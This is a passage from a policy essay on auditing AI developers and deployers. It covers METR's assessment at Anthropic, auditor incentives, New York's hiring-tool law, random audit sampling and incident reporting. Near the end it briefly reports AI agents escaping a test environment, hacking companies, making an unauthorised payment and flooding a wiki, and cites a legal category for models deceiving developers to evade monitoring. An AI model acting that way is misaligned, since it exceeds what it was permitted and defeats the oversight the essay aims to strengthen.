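The most detailed recent example of an outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took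 no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR also checked one of Anthropic's public claims against the private version of the same report. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section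 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models in use in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor who had seen only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

The assessment has two limits as a model for regulators. The first is that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check its judgement and have to trust it. A regulator could solve most of this problem by having a second team with the same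 access re-examine part of the evidence in private.

The second limit is that Anthropic volunteered. A company with more to hide would probably have said no, so voluntary assessments may make the industry look better than it is.

METR's depth of access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although its work covered one topic and not the whole company. A shorter evaluation two months earlier, before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1, was closer to AAL-1. For that evaluation, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to run its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary.

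### An experiment with auditors in India

Private organisations like METR will probably do much of the auditing of AI developers, and the companies often choose their own auditors. A different experiment in Gujarat, on auditors rather than inspectors, shows how badly this arrangement can go wrong and how to improve it.

Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

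- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent readings showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

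This is strong evidence that who pays auditors and who checks their work can matter as much as how often audits take place. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so it is impossible to tell which had the largest effect. The random re-checks may have been essential, since an auditor with guaranteed pay and no supervision has little reason to work hard.

AI regulators could copy most of the scheme. Developers could pay into a fund, and the regulator could set the fees and have a second team repeat a random tenth of the tests. Assigning auditors at random is harder. Few organisations have the skills, some will have business ties to particular developers, and a developer may reasonably object to an auditor that has just worked at its main rival. The regulator could draw from a short list of qualified auditors without these conflicts, and change the auditor every few years. The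 result may also transfer imperfectly, because a pollution reading is a number that a second engineer can reproduce, whereas two competent, honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who works at the company all year can make random checks far more easily than one who arrives for each audit. In an essay earlier in the autumn of 2026, Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to the idea and has since begun working with such evaluators. The follow-up essay in November makes them one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

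It is unclear whether such a law will pass. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but thinks the White House may respond coolly. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

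Embedded evaluators have clear advantages for the checks described here. They can pick a training run at random and examine it the next day, and they can notice if a list leaves something out. They can also examine models before release. Bodkin and colleagues point out that some recent incidents involved models that companies were using internally but had not released, which an audit triggered by a public release would miss.

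The main risk is that evaluators who work in the same office as the developers will come to share their views. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having an outside team repeat some of their checks. It also matters who can dismiss them, because evaluators whom the company can remove after an awkward finding are in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat.

### How often to audit when models change every few weeks

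On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). METR had 10 business days to evaluate Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a team evaluating the four Google DeepMind models one after another would have taken eight weeks. An assessment as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would have taken longer than the seven weeks in which all four were released.

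The right interval between audits depends on what the auditor examines, because some findings go out of date faster than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares these rates for a company's own auditors, but the same reasoning applies to outside auditors. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about security and monitoring systems last longer, and those about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest.

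Gomez and colleagues give an example of how fast the risks can change. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people using its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing the operations. By November, it had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Yearly audits done each summer would not have caught the change until the following year.

Calendar audits work for the parts of a company that change slowly. A yearly governance review is normal in other industries and gives companies time to prepare documents. Auditing everything each quarter would be expensive and could take safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for companies that have had a serious incident.

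**Release-triggered audits** suit the models. Auditors should examine every major new model before its release, and any model much more capable than its predecessors before employees start using it widely. Deciding which updates are major is difficult because a company can describe a large change as a small one. Suppose a company makes 26 updates a year and calls five of them major. The regulator could audit those five and another five drawn at random from the remaining 21. If the company had passed off four major changes as minor, the regulator would have about a 70 percent chance of drawing at least one of them. The company could release the updates it calls minor without waiting, since auditors can examine them afterwards.

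Audits triggered by an incident are also useful, but they aren't quick. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so a regulator may need the power to halt use of a system in the meantime.

Continuous audits use software to detect changes, such as a filter being switched off or a model starting to answer requests it used to refuse. They can catch within hours changes that a yearly audit would take months to find. However, they require a large investment and find only the kinds of change that somebody thought to look for. Auditors should therefore also examine the logs by hand for some randomly chosen dates.

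Brundage and colleagues propose a sensible rule: an audit report should list the conditions on which its conclusions depend, such as the model version and the safeguards in place, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. A developer that releases a new model every two weeks would then have to choose between slowing down, paying for more audits, and admitting that its latest model has no valid audit.

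## Auditing the many organisations that use AI systems

A regulator can easily name the dozen or so companies that build the most capable AI models, but it would struggle to name every employer that screens job applicants with software or every landlord that scores tenants. Like the worksites OSHA inspects, the organisations that use AI are numerous and varied, and most have never been audited. A regulator needs a list of them before it can choose which to audit, whether by risk or at random.

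### Building the list

The cheapest way to build a list of AI deployers to sample from is to have them register themselves. But registering makes an audit more likely, so employers with doubts about their software have the most reason to stay off the list. Governments depend on self-reporting even for their own departments. New York City, for example, relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

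As first passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to register high-risk AI systems in an EU database and public authorities to register their use of them. A private employer that buys a hiring tool doesn't have to register, so the database would list the tool but not the employers that use it. Digital Policy Alert reports that amendments adopted in June 2026 changed the registration requirement, so the details may differ when the rules take effect.

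Vendors' customer lists are more promising. Most employers that use hiring tools lease them from a vendor or recruitment platform, as Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024). If a regulator could require vendors to hand over these lists, a few dozen requests might identify thousands of deployers. The lists would still miss employers that built their own tools and managers who ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank applications.

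A register of all businesses would include the employers that use screening software, but most businesses on it would be irrelevant. If one employer in ten uses the software, the regulator has to contact about 2,000 to find 200. It could contact them by letter, make a reply compulsory, and send auditors to a few randomly chosen employers that say they don't use it.

The regulator can also use a random survey to estimate how many deployers its list misses. Suppose the vendors' lists name 6,000 deployers in a city. A survey of randomly chosen employers finds 100 that use screening software, and 60 are on the vendors' lists. The lists then cover about 60 percent of deployers, which implies a total of roughly 10,000. With a sample of 100, the total could be from about 8,600 to 11,900. It could also be higher, because an employer that lies in the survey may be missing from the vendors' lists too.

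If a regulator audits only registered deployers, the easiest way to avoid an audit is not to register. The regulator therefore has to reserve some audits for unregistered businesses and make the penalty for failing to register at least as large as the penalty for registering a faulty system. New York City did neither when it began regulating hiring tools.

### Local Law 144

New York was the first city in the world to require audits of commercial hiring software. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

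The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can keep using its tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Software that marks down applicants for past illness could still get a perfect result if it treated men and women of every race equally.

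Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and one could escape the law by saying that its recruiters' opinions count as much as the software's score.

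### How few employers posted audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

The study can't show how many of the 95 percent of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, might still have been looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report on an obscure page. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

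Some employers also seem to have kept bad results private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. An employer's lawyers might reasonably advise against posting a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.6 is useful evidence for a rejected applicant who sues.

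These figures come from the law's first months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits posted by 31 organisations, including about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Of these audits, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some organisations publish unflattering results. But the results are hard to interpret because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Many organisations also seem to have ignored the requirement to audit every year. Of 25 audit reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13.

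The search took hundreds of hours over more than a year because the city has no central register of audits. Some employers also overwrote old audits when they posted new ones. A regulator could solve both problems by making employers send it a copy of every audit.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible for enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They write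 for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so benefits from strict enforcement.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Nobody has established how many of these broke the law, and the department declined to investigate them all fully.

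The choice of companies is a bigger problem than the missed violations. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed companies with published audits, and the department took its 32 from those lists. It was therefore looking for violations among the employers that had done most to comply, and its sample excluded any employer that had ignored the law completely.

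In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to see any, since it received very few complaints and rarely looked for violations itself. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It cited limited resources in rejecting proposals to find out why so few people complain and to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint.

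Wright and colleagues write that the law does not empower the department to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. The Comptroller's view seems more plausible because the department reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints and its commissioner can issue subpoenas.

The main weakness was probably the low chance of being fined, rather than the size of the fine. A fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year. If fixing a tool costs $20,000, the deterrence formula from the inspection studies implies that an employer would comply in advance if its chance of paying that fine were at least 3.5 percent (20,000 / (547,500 + 20,000)). For an employer that had posted nothing, the actual chance was probably close to zero.

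Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The record up to June 2025 still shows what happens when a regulator waits for complaints, but it may not describe how the city will enforce the law in future.

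### Why rejected applicants don't complain

A worker beside an unguarded press can see the danger, knows who is responsible and can ask colleagues whether it worries them too, whereas a job applicant gets a short rejection email and never sees the software, the score or the other applicants.

Even an applicant who knew their score would find it hard to tell that anything was wrong. Suppose a tool should advance 20 percent of applicants who have taken time off for illness, but a fault cuts that to 15 percent. Out of 100 such applicants, the tool rejects 85, including 80 it would have rejected without the fault. None of the 85 can tell whether they are among the five rejected because of it. The fault shows up only when somebody compares results for hundreds of applicants, and usually only the employer and the vendor can do that.

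Telling applicants about the tool helps only a little. A notice that an employer uses an automated tool gives an applicant no reason to suspect it of a particular fault. In the study by Wright and colleagues, trained students searching for these notices often failed to find them. Complaints can still alert a regulator to obvious failures, such as a form that crashes for screen reader users, but a regulator that relies on complaints will miss most faults in scoring.

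### Rules in the EU, Colorado and China

The EU's AI Act treats software that selects job applicants as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

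Once the rules apply, an employer will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks toys and electrical goods, will enforce these duties. EU product law requires them to set priorities by risk, taking account of complaints and a company's past violations. They could select a share of their checks at random, but they are not required to.

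Colorado's rules start sooner, on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). They replace an earlier AI law that the state repealed in May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new rules cover automated systems that influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main duties. Deployers must keep records and tell people before using such a system on them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, describe the system's role and say how to ask for a human review.

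These explanations should produce better complaints than New York's notices. An applicant who reads that the software counted a two-year employment gap against them can object to something specific. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and none of these duties gives that office a list of deployers.

Until 2030, deployers in Colorado also get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated. The fine in the deterrence formula is therefore effectively zero for a first offence, and an employer that cares only about money has no reason to fix its software until the attorney general writes to it. The attorney general also plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw,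 2026). The Chamber complains that this promise isn't binding, but the priority itself is worrying because most faults in screening software are probably accidental.

China uses lotteries much more. Since 2015, its central government has told agencies to use a system called "double random, one public". An agency keeps one list of firms and another of inspectors, draws from both at random, and publishes the inspection results. Drawing inspectors at random makes it harder for a firm to build a corrupt relationship with one. Under guidance from 2019, agencies should draw firms more often if they have poor records or pose high risks.

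The system could be applied to algorithms. Since 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion, which gives its internet regulator a list to sample from. It is unclear whether the regulator randomly selects which registered algorithms to check. The register covers online services, so it would be little help in finding employers that use hiring tools. Few inspectors anywhere can assess an algorithm, so a regulator that copied the double lottery should select inspectors at random only from those who can.

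### Dividing 200 audits among 10,000 deployers

Suppose a regulator has a list of 10,000 deployers and can carry out 200 audits a year. It puts 500 deployers in a high-risk group because they make decisions about many people, have failed an earlier audit or have attracted credible complaints. It draws 150 of the 500 for audit, and 50 of the other 9,500.

A deployer in the high-risk group has a 30 percent chance of an audit each year, and an 83 percent chance of at least one in five years. For the others, the chance is about 0.5 percent a year, or one audit every 190 years on average, which is far too low to deter anyone. By the deterrence formula, the fine needed to get one of them to make a $20,000 fix would be nearly $3.8 million, compared with about $47,000 in the high-risk group.

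The 50 audits are still worth doing, because they show the regulator what it is missing. If 5 of the 50 deployers fail, the estimated violation rate is 10 percent. The usual margin of error for a proportion *p* estimated from *n* audits is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8 percentage points either way. The number of violators among the 9,500 is therefore around 950, but it could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,740. (A method better suited to small samples gives a slightly higher range, of about 4 to 21 percent.)

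If none of the 50 fail, the regulator can be fairly confident only that the violation rate is below about 6 percent, which could still mean 550 violators. The arithmetic is the same as for random checks inside a developer.

The table shows what happens if the regulator divides the audits differently. It assumes that 40 percent of the high-risk group and 10 percent of the others are breaking the rules, and that an audit always detects a violation.

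| Audits: high-risk / others | Yearly chance of an audit: high-risk / others | Violators found | Margin of error for the others | Highest plausible rate if none of the others fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 0 | 40% / 0% | 80 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 180 / 20 | 36% / 0.2% | 74 | ±13 points | 14% |
| 150 / 50 | 30% / 0.5% | 65 | ±8 points | 6% |
| 100 / 100 | 20% / 1.1% | 50 | ±6 points | 3% |
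| 10 / 190 | 2% / 2% | 23 | ±4 points | 1.6% |

Each audit moved out of the high-risk group finds 0.3 fewer violators on average. Moving the first 50 means finding 15 fewer violators, but it gives the regulator a rough estimate of the violation rate among the 95 percent of deployers it otherwise knows nothing about. Moving another 50 means finding 15 fewer again, and narrows the margin of error by only about 2 percentage points. The regulator would do better to keep to 50 random audits a year and combine several years of results. After four years it would have 200 random audits and a margin of about 4 points, provided the violation rate hadn't changed much.

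The regulator should be most reluctant to cut the random audits to zero. In this example, it has correctly identified a high-risk group that is four times as likely to break the rules, but that group contains only 200 violators. The other 950, more than 80 percent of the total, are in the rest of the list.

A simple lottery also gives small and large firms the same chance of being audited. Suppose 100 of the 9,500 deployers handle half of all job applications. A draw of 50 would include none of them nearly 60 percent of the time, so the regulator would learn how many employers have faulty systems but little about how many applicants are affected. The regulator could move these 100 into the high-risk group or weight the lottery by the number of people affected.

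Refusals can also make the estimate unreliable. If 10 of the 50 deployers refuse an audit and 4 of the other 40 fail, the failure rate in the sample could be anywhere between 8 percent (4 of 50) and 28 percent (14 of 50). Deployers that refuse are probably more likely to fail than the rest, so the regulator needs the power to compel an audit, or at least to treat a refusal as a failure.

### Auditing the vendor or its customers

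Many deployers use the same few products. The 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected covered tools from 22 vendors. If a fault is in the vendor's model, auditors who check its customers one at a time will find the same fault repeatedly, while one audit of the vendor could lead to a correction for all of them.

Let *m* be the number of customers a vendor has, *s* the share of the harm at each customer that comes from the shared model, and *k* the cost of a vendor audit, measured in customer audits. If audits find every fault they look for and customers are about the same size, auditing the vendor prevents more harm for the money when

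s × m > k.

Suppose a vendor audit costs as much as ten customer audits. Auditing a vendor with 300 customers is then better than spending the same money on customer audits if the vendor's model causes more than about 3 percent of the harm. If the vendor has only five customers, auditing it is never better, because auditing all five customers costs half as much.

The vendor also has enough data to reveal faults that one customer's records would not. An employer with only 40 applicants who took time off for illness can't reliably tell a selection rate of 15 percent from one of 20 percent. A vendor with 300 such customers has data on 12,000 of these applicants, enough to make the difference obvious.

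A regulator could also test the model directly. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at minimum have "black-box" access, meaning they can send a system inputs of their choosing and see the outputs. An auditor could submit thousands of pairs of invented applications, identical except that one in each pair has a six-month gap for illness, and compare the scores. The vendor would not have to reveal how its model works.

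Such a test can't show what customers do with the scores. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for jobs, and 52 percent of the men and 48 percent of the women score in the top half, but 12 percent of the men and only 8 percent of the women score in the top tenth. An employer that interviews the top half has an impact ratio of 0.92, which looks fine, while one that interviews only the top tenth has a ratio of 0.67. For tools that give scores, Local Law 144 bases the ratio on the share of each group above the median, so the audited ratio would be 0.92 for both employers.

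The law also lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from many of the vendor's customers, even though the pool may include little or none of the employer's own data. Gerchick and colleagues think the audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue probably include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling is a good way to find a fault in the shared model. But if one employer has set a harmful cut-off or uses the tool for a job it wasn't designed for, pooled data can easily hide the problem, and only an audit of that employer would find it.

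The choice between vendor and customer audits also depends on whom the regulator has power over. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, and Wright and colleagues point out that the city can't regulate vendors based elsewhere. The EU's AI Act reaches much further, covering any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (see the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Colorado's law covers both developers and deployers. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for and what its known limits are, and in a discrimination case under state law the two share liability according to fault.

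The workplace studies offer only an analogy here. When one plant was inspected, other plants with the same owner also improved, but that owner could order changes at all of them. A vendor's customers use the same software but have no common manager, so they are in some ways more like the inspected plant's competitors, for which the estimates were too uncertain to establish any effect. A correction to a shared model would instead reach customers through a software update, and nobody appears to have measured how often vendors make such corrections after an audit or how quickly customers install them.

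A regulator should therefore audit the largest vendors and still check some of their customers. In the example with 200 audits, it could use the resources for 50 of the 150 high-risk audits to audit five vendors with 300 customers each. That would check the models behind 1,500 deployers' decisions, but a high-risk deployer's chance of an audit would fall from 30 to 20 percent, so the regulator would catch fewer employers that misuse a sound product. If several customers of one vendor fail in the same way, the regulator should audit that vendor next and warn its other customers straight away.

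## Finding out whether AI audits prevent harm

A regulator could divide its audits sensibly between vendors and their customers and might still not know whether fewer people were being harmed. Researchers could find out whether safety inspections reduced injuries because others had already counted the injured workers.

### Where the injury counts came from

A serious injury is fairly easy to count, because a worker misses at least a day of work and several people usually know why. American employers with more than ten workers generally have to log every injury that needs more than first aid, and OSHA's yearly survey took its totals from these logs. The logging rule covers only about 17 percent of private worksites, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The exempt worksites are small or in low-hazard industries, so they weren't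 on OSHA's target lists.

Insurance claims provide a second count of injuries. An injured worker has a reason to claim compensation even if the employer would rather not report the injury. *Research Synthesis*, from the Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, suggests that the claims used in the California study may capture injuries better than surveys in which firms report their own.

OSHA also checked the logs at random. For the 2006 records, it sampled from about 117,000 workplaces, and inspectors completed 241 usable audits in which they compared the log with other employee records (OSHA 2009). A workplace passed if its log was at least 95 percent accurate. About 98 percent passed for all recordable injuries and illnesses, and 96 percent for the more serious cases that make up the DART rate. A few workplaces accounted for most of the missing cases.

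GAO was less confident in these checks. OSHA didn't always require inspectors to interview workers, the only source of information independent of the employer. The audits also took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. An injury that was missing from all of the employer's files would therefore go unnoticed. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed said employers or workers had pressed them to give too little treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded. A GAO review from the late 1980s cites two studies in which about a quarter of employers had under-recorded injuries.

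Workplaces probably have more injuries than they log, but that alone wouldn't invalidate a trial. If workplaces randomly selected for inspection and those not selected both log 80 percent of their injuries, the percentage difference in injuries between the two groups is still correct.

### How an inspection can change the records

The comparison fails if the inspection changes what employers record. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which raises the number of reported injuries. But a manager may leave injuries out, believing that a low injury rate will keep inspectors away, and reported injuries would then fall without anyone being safer.

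Johnson and colleagues could not measure either effect directly, but they took precautions. They used serious injuries as their main outcome because employers are less likely to leave those out. Nearly all the workplaces they studied had at least 40 employees, and small employers under-report more. When they excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping (about 7 percent of the drawn group and 4 percent of the undrawn group), the estimated benefit grew slightly.

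That last check is imperfect because inspections lead to record-keeping citations, so dropping the cited workplaces slightly upsets the balance the lottery created. The California result is more reassuring because it comes from insurance claims rather than employers' logs.

### What gets counted in AI

Nothing like the injury log exists for harm from AI. California's reporting law for developers comes closest, but it covers very few events. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

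- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured;
- a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could cause more than $1 billion of damage, results in harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

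Only the last category can apply before anyone has been harmed. Legislators had narrowed some of the others to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said this did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

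The reports California does receive are exempt from its public-records law. Starting in January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. Outside researchers couldn't use the summary to compare audited developers with unaudited ones, but the state could make that comparison using the original reports.

California may soon collect more evidence on AI safety. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the state's AI law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials have since recommended wider incident reporting and compulsory outside testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

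The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. The term includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by hiring software could count. But the supplier would have to discover the discrimination before reporting it, and the Act's duties for hiring software haven't taken effect yet.

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news stories and company documents. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers several escapes and breaches at companies including Hugging Face and Modal. A researcher would record one incident by counting entries, but at least two by counting the companies breached. A total based on news coverage also rises when journalists become more interested in AI, and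 it will rarely include cases such as a job applicant rejected by an AI system.

Counts based on company documents mostly reflect how much each company publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list graded by severity, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but this doesn't mean Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. The list also warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents.

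OpenAI began publishing reports under its own disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It often discovered incidents late. For example, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until September (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

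Voluntary disclosure also misses some incidents. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had written on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events.

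### When more reports mean less harm

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. With wider monitoring, OpenAI should find more of the cases that occur, but fewer should occur because of the internet block. Nobody will be able to separate these two effects using next year's total alone.

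An audit can have the same double effect. Suppose a company's AI agents cause 100 incidents a year and its staff notice 30 percent of them. An audit leads the company to improve its safeguards, which cuts incidents to 80 a year, and its monitoring, so staff notice 60 percent of them.

| | Real incidents | Share noticed | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 100 | 30% | 30 |
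| After the audit | 80 | 60% | 48 |

Harm has fallen by 20 percent, but reports of it have risen by 60 percent. If the regulator punished the company for the increase, other companies would have a good reason to stop looking for harm.

A regulator could correct for this by having outsiders search a random sample of logs at both audited and unaudited companies. The outsiders would check what share of the incidents they found had already been reported. Dividing each group's reports by its share gives the real totals (30 / 0.3 = 100 and 48 / 0.6 = 80). This method requires good logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

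The number of violations auditors find is a poor substitute for a measure of harm, although it is easier to collect. It depends on how hard the auditors look. When New York City and the State Comptroller reviewed the same 32 companies, they reached very different totals.

The results for machine-guard citations suggest that fixing a violation may also do little to prevent harm. A company can post a missing notice about its hiring software and still reject the wrong people. The drop in violations at repeat inspections could mean that workplaces are safer, or only that managers have learned what officers check.

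### A trial among deployers

A regulator could run a randomized trial of audits among AI deployers, because there are enough of them and it can't audit them all anyway. It would need to measure a harm that someone other than the deployer can count. For insurers, lenders and landlords that use AI to decide applications, independent reviewers could rejudge a random sample of decisions from every deployer in the trial each year. They would count each decision they found clearly wrong as an incident. For hiring software, testers could instead submit paired applications.

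The trial could work like this:

1. **Fix the list.** The regulator lists the deployers and sorts them into risk groups before drawing anyone.
2. **Draw within each group.** It can draw a larger share of the high-risk group, as long as it avoids selection bias by comparing drawn deployers only with undrawn ones from the same group.
3. **Secure the outcome data.** The reviewers need a legal right to records from both groups, and shouldn't know which deployers the regulator audited. OSHA's second trial failed largely because nobody had made sure of its injury data.
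4. **Publish the analysis plan.** The plan names the main harm, the period, the statistical method and the treatment of missing data before anyone sees the results.
5. **Compare by draw.** The main result is the assignment effect. Moving deployers that avoid their audits to the other group would leave the audited group with the more cooperative ones.

Auditing undrawn deployers after serious complaints will make the difference between the groups smaller, but refusing to act would be worse.

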